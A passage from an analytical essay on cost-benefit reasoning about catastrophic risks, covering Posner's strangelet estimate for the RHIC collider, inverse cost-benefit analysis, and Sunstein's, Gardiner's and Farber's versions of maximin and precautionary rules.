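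The benefits are as uncertain as the risk. Posner pointed out that earlier accelerators had contributed to medical scanners, computer chips and superconductors, but he expected little of commercial value from RHIC in the near future. He used $250 million a year in his calculation, then said he thought the true value might be close to zero or even negative. Parson expected others to defend a figure of $1 billion. A reader who shares Posner's doubts can reject the collider without considering strangelets, although a benefit of $1 billion could justify it even at his estimate of the risk.

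### Where the 1 in 10 million came from

According to Parson, Posner interpolated between the two laboratories' limits. Brookhaven's case III limit was 1 in 5 million per year, or 1 in 500,000 over ten years, and Posner's book, as The Harvard Crimson reported, gave 1 in 500,000 as the ten-year figure. Parson, however, thought that Posner had taken 1 in 5 million from an early draft and that the committee had later changed it to 1 in 500,000.

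Posner probably averaged 1 in 5 million and CERN's 1 in 500 million, which gives 1 in 9.9 million. This is a poor way to combine two upper limits, because if both arguments are sound, the risk must be below the lower one. The midpoint in orders of magnitude is 1 in 50 million, which would give the collider a net value of $321 million. The net value turns negative when the risk exceeds about 1 in 12 million, which is very close to Posner's figure.

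He also counted the risk separately in each of the ten years. The physicist Joseph Kapusta, in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, explained that odds of this kind differ from a lottery's because they largely reflect doubt about the laws of nature. Somebody eventually wins a lottery, but a collider might run forever without doing any harm. If RHIC would either make a dangerous strangelet in its first year or never make one, a 1 in 10 million chance would apply once to the whole run. The expected loss would then be about $60 million instead of $500 million, and the collider would be worth about $360 million.

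The same distinction determines how reassuring a safe year is. Posner argued that RHIC's first four years of operation had not changed the probability of disaster. He wrote that someone who steps on a suspected land mine and survives should worry much less about stepping on it again, but that four safe years did nothing to disprove a probability that was already tiny. Stone replied that under Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, the safe years should lower the estimate. Posner is nearly right if every year is a separate 1 in 10 million gamble, because four safe years were almost certain anyway. But if the doubt is about the laws of nature, Stone has the better argument, although nobody would have survived to record a disaster.

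### Whether to build the collider or close it

Posner's figures imply that the government should not have built RHIC but, having built it, should have kept it running. By 2004 the $600 million was already spent, and closing the collider would not have recovered it. Another year of operation would have brought $250 million in benefits against $130 million in running costs and $60 million in expected loss, a net gain of $60 million. Stone reports that Posner instead took the calculation as a reason to close RHIC, at least temporarily.

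For the same reason, every extra year of operation makes the original investment look better. By Posner's figures, the project breaks even after about twelve years, and RHIC was still running in 2014.

The case against a proposed upgrade, RHIC-II, was stronger because Brookhaven had not yet built it. The upgrade would have produced up to 40 times as many collisions, so if the risk grew in proportion, the expected loss would have risen to $2.4 billion a year. Posner thought the costs, benefits and probabilities of RHIC-II were too uncertain for an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. He instead used what he called the tolerable-windows approach, which involves finding a range of measures that are neither grossly inadequate nor grossly excessive. He concluded that the upgrade should wait while physicists did more research.

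Parson thought the RHIC calculation was useful because it made people ask what the collider was good for, but he doubted it would help them decide. The only evident way to limit the risk is to stop or restrict a field of research. He expected people to choose between caution and the pursuit of knowledge on other grounds, then find numbers to justify their choice. In *Invading the Moon*, Healy (2004) similarly thought such exercises were "good geeky fun" that taught people about the techniques but settled little about what to do.

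### Working backwards from spending

For bioterrorism and abrupt climate change, Posner had no probability to put into a calculation like the one for RHIC. Inverse cost-benefit analysis was his way around this. He divided E, the yearly spending against a disaster, by L, the loss it would cause:

implied probability = E / L

At this probability, the expected loss equals the spending. Posner concluded that if the true probability seems much higher, the government is spending too little. The method rearranges the Hand formula to solve for the probability, with spending as the burden. The result describes the government's behaviour and is not evidence of how large the danger is, because the implied probability is zero whenever a government spends nothing.

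| Disaster | Yearly spending | Loss | Implied yearly probability | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid that kills everyone | $3.9 million | $600 trillion | 1 in 154 million | 1 in 50 million to 1 in 100 million a year |
| Asteroid that kills 1.5 billion people | $3.9 million | $3 quadrillion | 1 in 769 million | 1 in 250,000 a year |
| Biological attack that kills 100 million Americans | $2 billion | $1 quadrillion | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 a year (Parson's guess) |
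| Abrupt climate change | $1.7 billion | $66.6 trillion | 1 in 39,000 | 0.1% to several percent over a century (Parson) |

The case for more spending is clearest for the smaller asteroid. Its expected loss of $12 billion a year is about 3,000 times what governments were spending, so its estimated probability is about 3,000 times the one implied by that spending. For the asteroid that would kill everyone, the estimated and implied probabilities differ by at most a factor of three, so the spending looks roughly right. An analyst who considered only the worst impact would miss the strongest argument for better telescopes. Parson made the related point that moderate disasters can contribute more to the expected loss than extreme ones because they are so much more likely.

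Pairing a disaster with the wrong probability can hide this difference. Ronald Bailey's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*, a report in Reason on a talk Posner gave in 2005, pairs the death of 1.5 billion people with the larger asteroid's probability, 1 in 50 million to 1 in 100 million. With that pairing, the estimated probability is only 8 to 15 times the implied one.

Posner's implied probability for climate catastrophe is ten times too small, as Parson noticed. Page 182 of Posner's book gives it as 1 in 388,000, and Posner repeated this number in the talk, but $66.6 trillion divided by $1.7 billion is about 39,000. Parson also found that Posner had counted spending on climate science but left out about $3 billion a year for new technology. After correcting the spending and moving the loss a few decades into the future, Parson put the implied probability at about 1 in 10,000 a year.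 That is within the range of his own estimates, so current spending might be about right. On the most cautious assumptions, he thought spending should be up to ten times higher.

The method is least useful for strangelets. Posner asserted that nobody was spending anything to reduce the risk, which makes the implied probability zero. Parson allowed for $1 million a year in safety studies and delays, which raises it to 1 in 600 million. Neither figure helps, because a bigger budget for safety studies does not make the collisions safer.

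### Why the rule works only in a special case

How much a government should spend depends on what the spending would achieve as well as on the size of the danger. Parson showed this with a short piece of algebra. Let P(E) be the probability of disaster that remains when the government spends E. The government wants to minimise the sum of its spending and the expected loss:

total cost = E + P(E) × L

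At the minimum, one more dollar of spending reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. Writing P′(E) for the change in probability caused by an extra dollar, which is negative:

−P′(E) × L = 1

Now suppose that P(E) = kE^(−a). Here k sets the general level of danger, and a is the elasticity, which measures how well spending works. Spending 1% more reduces the probability by about a%. Under this formula, −P′(E) equals aP/E. Substituting this into the previous equation gives aPL/E = 1, or:

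E/L = aP

Posner's rule compares E/L with P, so it identifies the best level of spending only when a is 1.

Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion, the government spends $100 million a year to prevent it, and the remaining risk is 1 in 1,000 a year. The implied probability is 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the actual risk, so Posner's rule suggests the government should spend more. But if a is 0.1, it is already spending the right amount. Doubling the budget would cost another $100 million and reduce the probability by only 7%, which would save $67 million in expected loss. If a is 1, doubling the budget would halve the probability and save $500 million, so the government should spend more.

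Parson also described two extreme cases. If no measure can reduce the risk, the best budget is zero, however terrible the disaster. If a cheap measure can eliminate the risk, the best budget may be far below the original expected loss. Posner knew about the distinction behind this objection. He had shown in a 1972 article that the Hand formula leads people to take the right amount of care if it compares the extra cost of a precaution with the extra reduction in expected harm. In *Catastrophe* he compared totals instead, and gave each disaster a single probability without asking how existing spending had affected it.

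Posner replied that he intended the method only for order-of-magnitude comparisons, and acknowledged that he had not studied the cost or effectiveness of particular measures. Parson was willing to tolerate the rule on those terms. The formula shows when this defence succeeds. A tenfold gap between the true and implied probabilities disappears if a is 0.1, which is quite possible. To close the gap for the smaller asteroid, a would have to be about 1 in 3,000, so that doubling the budget would reduce the danger by only about 0.02%. That would be reasonable if nobody could ever deflect an asteroid or move people out of its way, but otherwise the case for spending more is strong.

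By the same standard, the RHIC calculation shows very little. Posner's probability was only 1.2 times the break-even value, and the available limits on the probability differed from one another by a much larger factor.

### Which spending to count

Bailey objected that Posner had counted too little of what the United States already did about bioterrorism. The $2 billion covered research and monitoring aimed directly at biological attacks. Bailey wanted to include military and intelligence operations against terrorists, medical biotechnology, and communication systems that could warn the public. He guessed that adding these would put the implied probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. He thought this would make it much harder to call the spending inadequate, especially as Posner had given no probability of his own.

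The objection is right in principle, but Bailey's numbers are too high. With a loss of $1 quadrillion, his range implies spending $100 billion to $1 trillion a year against this one danger. The higher figure was about twice the American defence budget at the time. Much of the spending he had in mind also served other purposes and would have continued without any concern about bioterrorism.

Analysts have no clean way to divide a hospital's or an army's budget among the dangers it helps to reduce, but they can largely avoid the problem by asking what the next dollar would achieve. Existing hospitals and armies have already reduced the probability of disaster, so analysts can take that effect as given and consider whether a new vaccine programme would reduce the probability further by enough to justify its cost.

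Fischhoff raised a more basic objection when he asked how anyone can call spending too low without knowing the size of the risk. In his review for Issues in Science and Technology, he complained that the book moved past this question too quickly and gave more attention to how much to spend once people had decided that a threat was real. He wrote that economists cannot work out the best use of resources against a threat when risk analysts cannot estimate its size.

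Posner has a partial answer, because his method doesn't require an exact probability. To conclude that $2 billion is too little, someone only needs to believe that the yearly chance of the biological attack is far above 1 in 500,000 and that more money would reduce it. A person can reasonably believe this without being able to choose between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. But it is still a judgement about probability, and Posner offered little support for it beyond saying that the true figure must be much higher. Fischhoff's question is therefore hardest to answer for strangelets, where informed people disagree about whether the danger exists.

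### Several catastrophes at once

Posner separately compared the costs and benefits of preventing each catastrophe. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, showed that this approach can fail even when the numbers are correct. In their simplest example, two catastrophes will certainly happen at a known future date unless society prevents them, and each would halve consumption. Because an extra dollar is worth more to people who have less, Martin and Pindyck measured welfare as the sum of −1/C today and −1/C at the future date, where C is consumption.

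If only one catastrophe threatened, people would give up to 33% of their consumption at both dates to prevent it. When the other also threatens, they would give up 40% to prevent the first, because they expect to be poorer and value what they have left more. But they would give up only 60% to prevent both, rather than 80%, because each sacrifice makes the next one more painful.

Now suppose that preventing either catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Each project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, since it is worth 40%. Yet society does best by preventing only one:

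| Choice | Welfare |
|---|---|
| Prevent neither | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | −4.73 |

Once people have decided to prevent one catastrophe, preventing the other is worth only a third of their remaining consumption, slightly less than the 35% it costs.

Many small projects can have the same effect as a few large ones. Martin and Pindyck considered a long list of identical small catastrophes. Preventing each one would bring a benefit worth 2% of consumption and cost 1.5%, so every project would pass a cost-benefit test on its own. But society should stop after preventing 17 of them if η, the term from the Ramsey equation, is 2, and after nine if η is 3. Dealing with the worst danger first can also be a mistake. In one of their examples with three catastrophes, the first is the best one to prevent if society prevents only one, but the best policy is to prevent the other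 two and accept the first.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to add deep cuts in emissions to several other expensive programmes. It hardly affects the case for spending a few million dollars on telescopes, because that is too small a share of the economy to change the value of anything else. Martin and Pindyck's main model also assumes that a catastrophe reduces consumption and can happen again, so its results do not apply directly to extinction.

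### Parson's verdict

Parson considered whether cost-benefit analysis was the wrong method for catastrophes or Posner had applied it badly. He thought a more disciplined analysis could work for asteroids and climate change, where governments mainly need to reduce risk at a reasonable cost. He thought it inadequate for colliders and bioterrorism, because people must decide together how much they value knowledge, security and liberty, and adding up what each person would pay does not capture that choice.

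He saw a hint of this in Posner's practice. When Posner recommended measures against bioterrorism, he stopped using the framework and relied on his view that defenders of civil liberties exaggerated the harm of new restrictions. Posner also recommended a tax on greenhouse-gas emissions without calculating how high it should be.

Parson's division is too sharp for colliders. Legislatures already weigh knowledge against other goods when they decide each year how much money to spend on physics, and an estimate of the danger can inform that decision without settling it. But his criticism of the RHIC calculation is right, because reasonable changes to its inputs can reverse its answer.

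### Checking a calculation of this kind

1. Make sure that the probability and the loss describe the same disaster, and that costs and risks cover the same period. Posner himself stressed that yearly protection costs belong beside yearly expected losses.
2. Find out whether the probability is an estimate or an upper limit, and whether the risk really arises afresh each year.
3. Leave out money that the decision can no longer save.
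4. Work out how far each input must move to reverse the answer, and compare that distance with the uncertainty in the input.
5. Ask how much the next dollar would reduce the danger.
6. Consider expensive projects together, because paying for one changes the value of the others.
7. Redo the arithmetic.

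## Choosing a rule when no probability can be given

Analysts cannot calculate an expected loss without a probability, and for some dangers nobody can supply one. Posner's inverse method does not supply it either, because it reveals only the probability that a government's spending implies. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) describes such dangers as a "major blind spot" in cost-benefit analysis and adds that decision science has no agreed solution. Sunstein worked on the problem for two decades, beginning with the faults of the precautionary principle.

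### Risks on every side

The strong form of the precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all", as Sunstein (2003) put it in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, because bans and delays carry risks too. Genetically modified crops may harm the environment, for example, but banning them may deprive very poor people of cheap, nutritious food.

Sunstein thought people overlook this because they focus on one danger and ignore both its probability and the dangers of preventing it. Clarke (2010), in *Cognitive bias and the precautionary principle*, questioned this part of the argument. People who overlook outcomes when they apply the precautionary principle may also overlook them in a cost-benefit analysis. Sunstein's best answer is that a written analysis at least gives critics something to check. David Dana, another law professor, argued that precaution can correct bad habits of thought.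 A company gains little from investigating the hazards of its own product, but a rule that restricts poorly understood products gives it a reason to find out more.

Mandel and Gathii (2006), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis versus the Precautionary Principle*, accepted that Sunstein's criticism of the precautionary principle had merit but rejected his alternatives. They thought his proposals in *Laws of Fear* did not solve the known problems of cost-benefit analysis or the practical problems of public deliberation, and did not settle how social values should shape the response to a threat. They also thought the precautionary principle could be reformulated to avoid his objection.

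They were right, because the objection defeats only a principle that covers every risk. If officials apply the principle only to catastrophes, it gives clear guidance whenever only one of the available options could end in catastrophe. Sunstein himself limited the principle in this way.

### Giving catastrophes their full weight

The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle calls for precautions against the worst case when that case is catastrophic. Sunstein gave three reasons for it. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss. Politicians delay precautions whose costs are immediate and whose benefits come much later. And officials cannot assign probabilities to some catastrophes, so they cannot calculate an expected loss.

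In its modest form, the principle only requires officials to give unlikely disasters their full expected value, as in ordinary cost-benefit analysis. A 1 in a million chance of 200 million deaths should count the same as 200 certain deaths.

In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein (2007) treated neglect of such dangers and panic about them as opposite mistakes. The modest form corrects both, because officials who follow it give a danger its full expected value and no more.

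It also conflicts with Posner's treatment of extinction. A 1 in 2 million chance of 400 million deaths has an expected loss of 200 lives, but Posner's hundredfold cut for risks below 1 in a million would reduce this to the equivalent of two.

A stronger form of Sunstein's principle adds a premium, so that officials spend more than the expected loss to prevent a catastrophe, much as a household pays more for fire insurance than its average loss from fires. One reason is that 200 million deaths at once could destroy the hospitals, farms and governments on which the survivors depend. If that doubles the harm done by each death, the 1 in a million chance should count as 400 expected deaths instead of 200. But an analyst who can estimate the extra damage should include it in the loss, and the modest form of the principle will then account for it.

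Spending more to prevent a catastrophe than to prevent the same expected loss of life elsewhere reflects aversion to risk and uses money that could save people from ordinary dangers. Suppose agencies can save a life elsewhere for $5 million. At that rate, removing an expected loss of 200 lives would justify spending $1 billion. A government that spends $2 billion gives up the 200 lives that the extra $1 billion could have saved elsewhere.

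Posner accepted what he called a "modest version" of the precautionary principle for a different reason. He thought that more wealth adds little to people's welfare in rich countries, so those countries should be reluctant to risk a disaster for further growth. Suppose a new technology will either double everyone's consumption or halve it. If every dollar added equally to welfare, the gamble would be worth taking if the chance of halving consumption was below two-thirds. On the measure of welfare that Martin and Pindyck used, −1/C, where C is consumption, that chance must be below one-third.

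The argument is persuasive for research that would mainly give rich people more to buy, but weaker for research that would help poor countries or cure diseases, because the welfare gains may be large. It also doesn't supply a missing probability, since it only changes how an analyst values the possible outcomes.

### When a range is enough

Officials who lack a probability often still know something about the outcomes. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, gave the example of a cybersecurity rule that would cost $100 million and bring benefits of $150 million to $5 billion. Nobody can say where in that range the benefits will fall, but the rule is worthwhile even at the low end. By the same reasoning, a government should not ban a technology that costs society $500 million and brings benefits of at least $600 million.

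He called uncertainty "bounded" when analysts can put limits on a probability. If they know only that the chance of disaster is between 1% and 5%, they can calculate the expected loss at both ends and see whether the decision changes. The method fails when the limits are too far apart. If a technology's costs and benefits could each be anywhere from zero to $900 billion, analysts have no break-even point to guide the decision.

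An old suggestion for such cases, the principle of insufficient reason, is to treat every possibility as equally likely. Sunstein considered this arbitrary. With strangelets, for example, the probability of disaster depends on how the possibilities are listed. It is one-half if they are "disaster" and "no disaster", but one-third if they are "no strangelet", "a harmless strangelet" and "a dangerous strangelet". The physics is the same in both cases, and neither figure is credible.

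### Maximin and its conditions

Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, needs no probabilities. The table below applies it to Posner's figures for RHIC before construction, treating the danger as a single probability for the whole run.

| Decision | If the collisions are harmless | If they destroy the Earth | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Gain of $424 million | Loss of $600 trillion | Loss of $600 trillion |
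| Do not build | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A government that follows maximin would not build the collider even if the chance of disaster were 1 in a trillion. If the chance were below about 1 in 1.4 million, a government that maximizes expected value would build it. At 1 in 50 million, the main CERN limit for a ten-year run, the expected loss is only $12 million, and the collider is worth about $412 million after subtracting that loss.

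The philosopher John Rawls had described when such a cautious rule might make sense. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what position they would hold in it. He thought they would use maximin because their situation had three features:

- They cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or can do so only very unreliably.
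- They care very little about gains above the minimum that the cautious choice guarantees.
- The other choices have outcomes that they could hardly accept.

Rawls called maximin a rule of thumb for special circumstances and thought it worked best when all three conditions held to a high degree. Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, applied these conditions to environmental policy in 2006. In his example, option A brings either $100 or a gunshot, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. With no idea of the probabilities, most people would choose B, since an extra $50 is not worth the risk of being shot. But if they knew that A would almost certainly pay the $100 and B would almost certainly bring the slap, they might choose A.

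Gardiner concluded that governments should take precautions against the worst case when Rawls's conditions hold. He thought they held for climate change, because its harms might be catastrophic, nobody could give reliable probabilities, and the world economy could afford to stabilise emissions. He made a similar case about genetically modified crops.

Gardiner also required the threat to be realistic. Without this condition, anyone could defeat any proposal by imagining a terrible result, however absurd. But as Sunstein observed, officials who dismiss an outcome as unrealistic have already made a judgement about its probability. Gardiner can reply that people may know a chance is trivial without being able to give a figure. That reply works for minor harms but less well for extinction, because at the dollar value Posner put on extinction, even a 1 in 1.4 million chance is enough to reject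 the collider. To dismiss a strangelet accident as too unlikely to consider, an official needs to know that its probability is below some such figure, and the physicists disagreed about that. The realism test therefore decides the collider case before maximin is applied.

Even on a familiar subject, these judgements can become outdated. In 1983 the social theorist Jon Elster recommended applying maximin to nuclear power, assuming that the best outcomes of the alternatives were equally good. He thought solar, wind and water power too doubtful to be more than "interesting side options". Sunstein asked what probability Elster was implicitly assuming when he wrote this.

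### Why Sunstein dropped one condition

Rawls's condition about small gains makes maximin easy to defend, but Sunstein thought it also made the rule nearly trivial. People should clearly remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe if doing so costs them $1 each, but real disputes usually concern expensive precautions. Deep, immediate cuts in greenhouse-gas emissions would raise energy prices and probably increase unemployment and poverty, so no government could care "very little, if anything" about what it gave up.

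He therefore dropped the requirement that caution should cost little and asked whether maximin could be justified when it was expensive. He thought it sometimes could, provided that the worst case is plausible and the precautions don't cost so much that they cause severe harm. Officials must also check whether the precautions could themselves cause a catastrophe. For example, a government that starts a war to prevent an unlikely nuclear attack may bring one about.

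The cost of precautions matters because there are many possible catastrophes. Sunstein imagined a society that faces a long list of catastrophic hazards with unknown probabilities and an equal number of lesser but still very bad hazards, some with a 90% chance of happening. A society that followed maximin would spend heavily on each possible catastrophe and might have nothing left for the disasters it can confidently expect. It might even impoverish itself without preventing anything. Martin and Pindyck reached a similar result about several catastrophes at once, but they had a probability for each and could work out where to stop, which maximin alone does not allow.

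With these limits, Sunstein's rule is no longer really maximin, since officials must weigh what they give up against how much worse the worst case is. This makes the rule more sensible, but less useful to an official who hoped to avoid such weighing.

### Whether a probability is always available

Many economists deny that this kind of uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman, following the statistician Leonard Savage, wrote that we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event. On this view, someone who flies rather than drives, or takes a dangerous job for extra pay, reveals an opinion about the odds. A government likewise never needs a rule for missing probabilities, because its best guess is a probability from which it can calculate an expected loss.

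Sunstein agreed that choices reveal such opinions about probability but denied that this made the opinions worth following. An economist could also calculate probabilities from how his two Labradors behave around cars and strangers. Elster gave the example of a political scientist who, if pressed, could state the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, though nobody would base a decision on it. Sunstein's own example was the chance that at least 100 million people will be alive in 10,000 years. He could say little about it except that it is probably above 0% and below 100%.

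These examples show that some probabilities have almost no evidence behind them, but not that a decision-maker can avoid using one. In the RHIC table, a government that refuses to build acts as if the chance of disaster is above 1 in 1.4 million, whether or not it has a number in mind, and a government that builds acts as if the chance is lower. Friedman's followers can therefore argue that maximin hides a probability judgement that officials ought to make openly. Sunstein's best reply is that a number invented for the purpose may gain undeserved authority, as Compton's three in a million did.

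The disagreement is narrower in practice because Sunstein accepts that pure uncertainty is rare in regulation and agencies can usually estimate a probability, or at least a range. Unprecedented dangers are among the exceptions, and for those the most useful calculation is often the break-even probability. Officials can then debate whether the true probability is plausibly above or below it, which is easier than estimating the true probability.

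### Whether maximin is too timid

Economists raised another objection to Rawls soon after his book appeared. Richard Musgrave argued that only infinitely risk-averse people would choose maximin, since most would accept a slightly lower minimum for the chance of much larger gains. Suppose option A offers a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and a 0.0001% chance of a terrible outcome, while option B offers a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of an outcome just short of terrible. Someone following maximin would choose B, which seems absurd.

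Sunstein replied that the example gives the probabilities, whereas maximin is for cases without them. The reply is correct about pure uncertainty, but he conceded that the objection has force when analysts know a range of probabilities. If they know that the chance of a terrible outcome is between 0.02% and 0.05%, following maximin could mean spending an enormous amount to remove a danger they know is small.

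A more recent version of the objection is that maximin can lead a decision-maker to ignore evidence. In *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023) studied decisions about whether to adopt a treatment when even unlimited data would not fully reveal its effect, for instance because the trial took place in a different population. They proved that in a large class of these problems, ignoring all the data is optimal under maximin.

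For example, suppose doctors know how well the old treatment works, but the new one could be better or worse. Favourable trial results can mislead, so doctors who adopt the new treatment after good results will sometimes adopt a harmful one. Never adopting it has a better worst case, and because maximin considers only the worst case, the doctors would have no reason to run the trial.

This is a serious defect in any rule that governs research. Physicists who wanted to build a collider could gather ever stronger evidence that it was safe, but the evidence would make no difference as long as a disaster remained conceivable. In practice, Gardiner's requirement that the threat be realistic gives evidence a role, because enough of it may persuade officials to stop considering the worst case. But the evidence would have no effect until it reached that point, when the worst case would drop out of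 the decision entirely.

Montiel Olea and colleagues also examined minimax regret, under which the decision-maker minimizes the largest possible shortfall from the choice that would have been best in hindsight. When the data leave enough unknown, infinitely many policies satisfy this rule, and all of them sometimes randomize the recommendation. For RHIC, minimax regret gives the same answer as maximin. The regret is $600 trillion from wrongly building and $424 million from wrongly refusing.

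### Keeping the choice open

Sunstein's other narrow rule, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, concerns irreversible decisions. Sunstein (2008) pointed out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is irreversible in one sense, since someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working never gets the afternoon back. He thought environmentalists who stressed irreversibility had two more useful ideas in mind. The first is that some losses, such as the extinction of a species, differ in kind from a loss of money, so no sum can really replace what is lost. The second is that some decisions destroy option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

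Sunstein argued that regulators should pay something to stay flexible when they face a possible loss that is irreversible and poorly understood, as investors routinely do when they buy options. For example, someone may buy land with gold under it even though mining now would lose money, because ownership brings the right to mine if costs fall.

Suppose a government must decide whether to release a new crop that will spread by itself, so nobody can recall it. The crop will yield $10 million in the first year. After that, it will either yield a further $80 million or lose $60 million, with equal chances. A year of laboratory tests would show which.

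| Decision | If the crop is harmless | If it is harmful | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never release | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Release now | $90 million | −$50 million | $20 million |
| Test for a year, then release only if harmless | $80 million | $0 | $40 million |

Release looks worthwhile in a conventional analysis that compares releasing the crop now with never releasing it. But testing first is worth $20 million more. This difference is the option value, the most the government should pay to keep its choice open. The case for delay depends on the release being irreversible. If the government could recall the crop after a year, releasing it at once would be worth $50 million on average and there would be no reason to wait.

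The same logic can support waiting to regulate. Suppose a government could order factories to install filters for $50 million, which nobody could recover if the pollution proved harmless. The pollution has an even chance of being harmful, and if it is, it will do $10 million of damage in the first year and $120 million later unless filters are installed. Ordering the filters now costs $50 million, and never ordering them costs $65 million on average. Waiting a year and ordering them only if the pollution proves harmful costs $30 million on average. But if the first year's damage would be $60 million, waiting costs $55 million on average, and the government should order the filters now.

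Climate policy involves irreversible losses whether governments act or wait, because money spent on new power stations is hard to recover and greenhouse gases can stay in the atmosphere for centuries. Sunstein contrasted "act, then learn" with "wait and learn", and leaned towards early cuts in emissions to preserve flexibility. He acknowledged that the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer had earlier estimated the cost of a ten-year delay as "trivially small". Irreversibility alone does not settle this disagreement, because the case for waiting depends on how much damage occurs during the delay and how much people learn from it.

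American law recognises the idea in several places. In their environmental reviews, federal agencies must disclose any irreversible commitment of resources, and courts consider irreparable environmental harm when deciding whether to grant preliminary injunctions. Circular A-4 of 2003, now in force again, suggests that agencies consider deferring a decision when the uncertainty comes from a lack of data, but warns that delay also has costs.

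Waiting is useful only if it brings information. For the LHC, some of the best evidence came from theory and from old stars, which physicists could study without running the machine. But the official safety review also drew on evidence from particles produced at RHIC, which could be obtained only by running RHIC. If running an experiment is the only way to learn whether it is dangerous, postponing it leaves the decision open but provides no new information for making it.

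The crop and filter examples also use probabilities. If the government knew nothing about the chance that the crop was harmful, it would still have a reason to test first, but it could not calculate how much the delay was worth. Option value is therefore most useful when uncertainty is likely to become a measurable risk.

### Weighing the best case as well

Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, proposed a rule between maximin and expected value. Farber, a law professor at Berkeley, called it the α-precautionary principle and wanted officials to answer three questions. What is the best outcome plausible enough to consider? What is the worst? And how much weight should each receive? If H_W is the harm in the worst case, H_B is the harm in the best case and α is a number between 0 and 1, the cost of a course of action is:

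α × H_W + (1 − α) × H_B

The weight on the worst case, α, ranges from 0, where only the best case counts, to 1, where only the worst case counts and the rule is maximin. Farber described α as a measure of pessimism that politicians and the public could understand and debate without statistics. The White House could publish standard values so that agencies would not differ greatly in their pessimism without a good reason.

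The rule can also combine rival models. Suppose one model of a proposal predicts $1 billion of harm and another predicts $10 billion, and nobody can tell which is right. An official who sets α at 0.7 would treat the harm as $7.3 billion.

Farber used climate change as his main example. If warming causes no net harm in the best case and $1 trillion of harm in the worst, an official who gives the two cases equal weight should be willing to spend $500 billion to avoid it. Farber then considered a much worse case, the complete collapse of the world economy, which he valued at $1 quadrillion, and an official so optimistic that α, the weight on the worst case, was only 0.01. Even if the best case was a $1 trillion gain from warming, the cost of doing nothing came to about $9 trillion. The estimate he relied on for the collapse, 10^16 dollars, is in fact $10 quadrillion. Correcting the error raises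 the cost to about $99 trillion, which strengthens his conclusion that almost any official should favour strong precautions.

He reached a milder conclusion about nanotechnology. Some nanomaterials had damaged the lungs of mice and the brains of fish, but the technology might also bring new cancer treatments, clean water and cheap renewable energy. Because the best case was so good, he opposed any attempt to stop the research, but favoured safety studies and limits on public exposure until more was known. The advice is sensible, but he didn't put numbers on the best or worst case, so it shows less about the rule than his climate example does.

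Although α is supposed to express an attitude, it works in the formula like a probability. An official with an α of 0.01 acts exactly like one who thinks the worst case has a 1% chance and the best case 99%. Farber allowed that hunches about likelihood could influence the choice. Friedman's followers would say, with some justification, that he was using probability under another name.

The difficulty is worse for extinction. With the figures for RHIC, the government should build only if α is below about 1 in 1.4 million. Even a self-described optimist would not mean to give the best case more than a million times the weight of the worst. For any ordinary value of α, the rule therefore leads to the same decision as maximin, unless the official decides that a strangelet is too implausible to count. Farber's rule works much better where the best and worst cases are closer in size.

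### Sunstein's later view

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein described maximin as "an appealing decision rule whenever uncertainty is present". Fifteen years later Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, called it "a terrible idea" for regulatory policy in general, because it was likely to make people worse off. The change is smaller than these phrases suggest, since he still allowed the rule under four conditions:

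1. The worst cases are very bad and not improbable.
2. They are highly improbable, but so bad that their expected loss is still large.
3. The probability distribution has a fat tail, so that extreme outcomes are likelier than people would normally expect.
4. Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.

In the first two cases, conventional cost-benefit analysis may already justify removing the danger, so maximin adds nothing. The real exceptions are fat tails and uncertainty, and even there he worried about precautions that are very costly or prevent very large gains.

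Sunstein had also come to give more attention to the best cases. Some technologies have a small or unknown chance of extraordinary benefits, which he called "miracles" and treated as the mirror image of worst cases. Suppose that, compared with a ban, allowing a technology would bring society $2 billion a year at best and cost it $10 million a year at worst. Under maximin, the government should ban the technology to avoid the possible $10 million loss. Sunstein thought it might reasonably follow maximax instead, choosing the option with the best possible outcome, because the two options' worst outcomes differ much less than their best outcomes.

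*Averting Catastrophe* (2021) developed the argument at book length, and the 2024 article restated it as two questions: how bad is the worst case compared with the other bad outcomes, and what would people lose by avoiding it? Sunstein thought officials could often answer both without probabilities. In one example, a cautious option has outcomes between −5 and 10, and a bolder one has outcomes between −6 and 15. Maximin favours the cautious option. But if the difference between −5 and −6 hardly matters and that between 10 and 15 is large, the bolder option looks better. If −6 means someone dies and −5 means nobody does, the cautious option is much more attractive.

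This is a rough cost-benefit analysis of whether to follow maximin. It works only if officials can say how much worse one outcome is than another, not just which is worse. Sunstein admitted that this may be hard when both outcomes are disasters, such as an uncontrolled pandemic and the damage from extreme measures to control it.

Sunstein thought a sensible society would guard against intolerable outcomes without giving up everything else. He found indirect support in experiments by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, who asked people to choose a rule for distributing income. Most people rejected both Rawls's rule of favouring the worst-off and the rule of maximising the average, and preferred the highest average that left nobody below a decent minimum. The comparison with catastrophic risk is suggestive, but a government can guarantee a minimum income far more easily than it can guarantee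 that no scientific experiment will ever go wrong.

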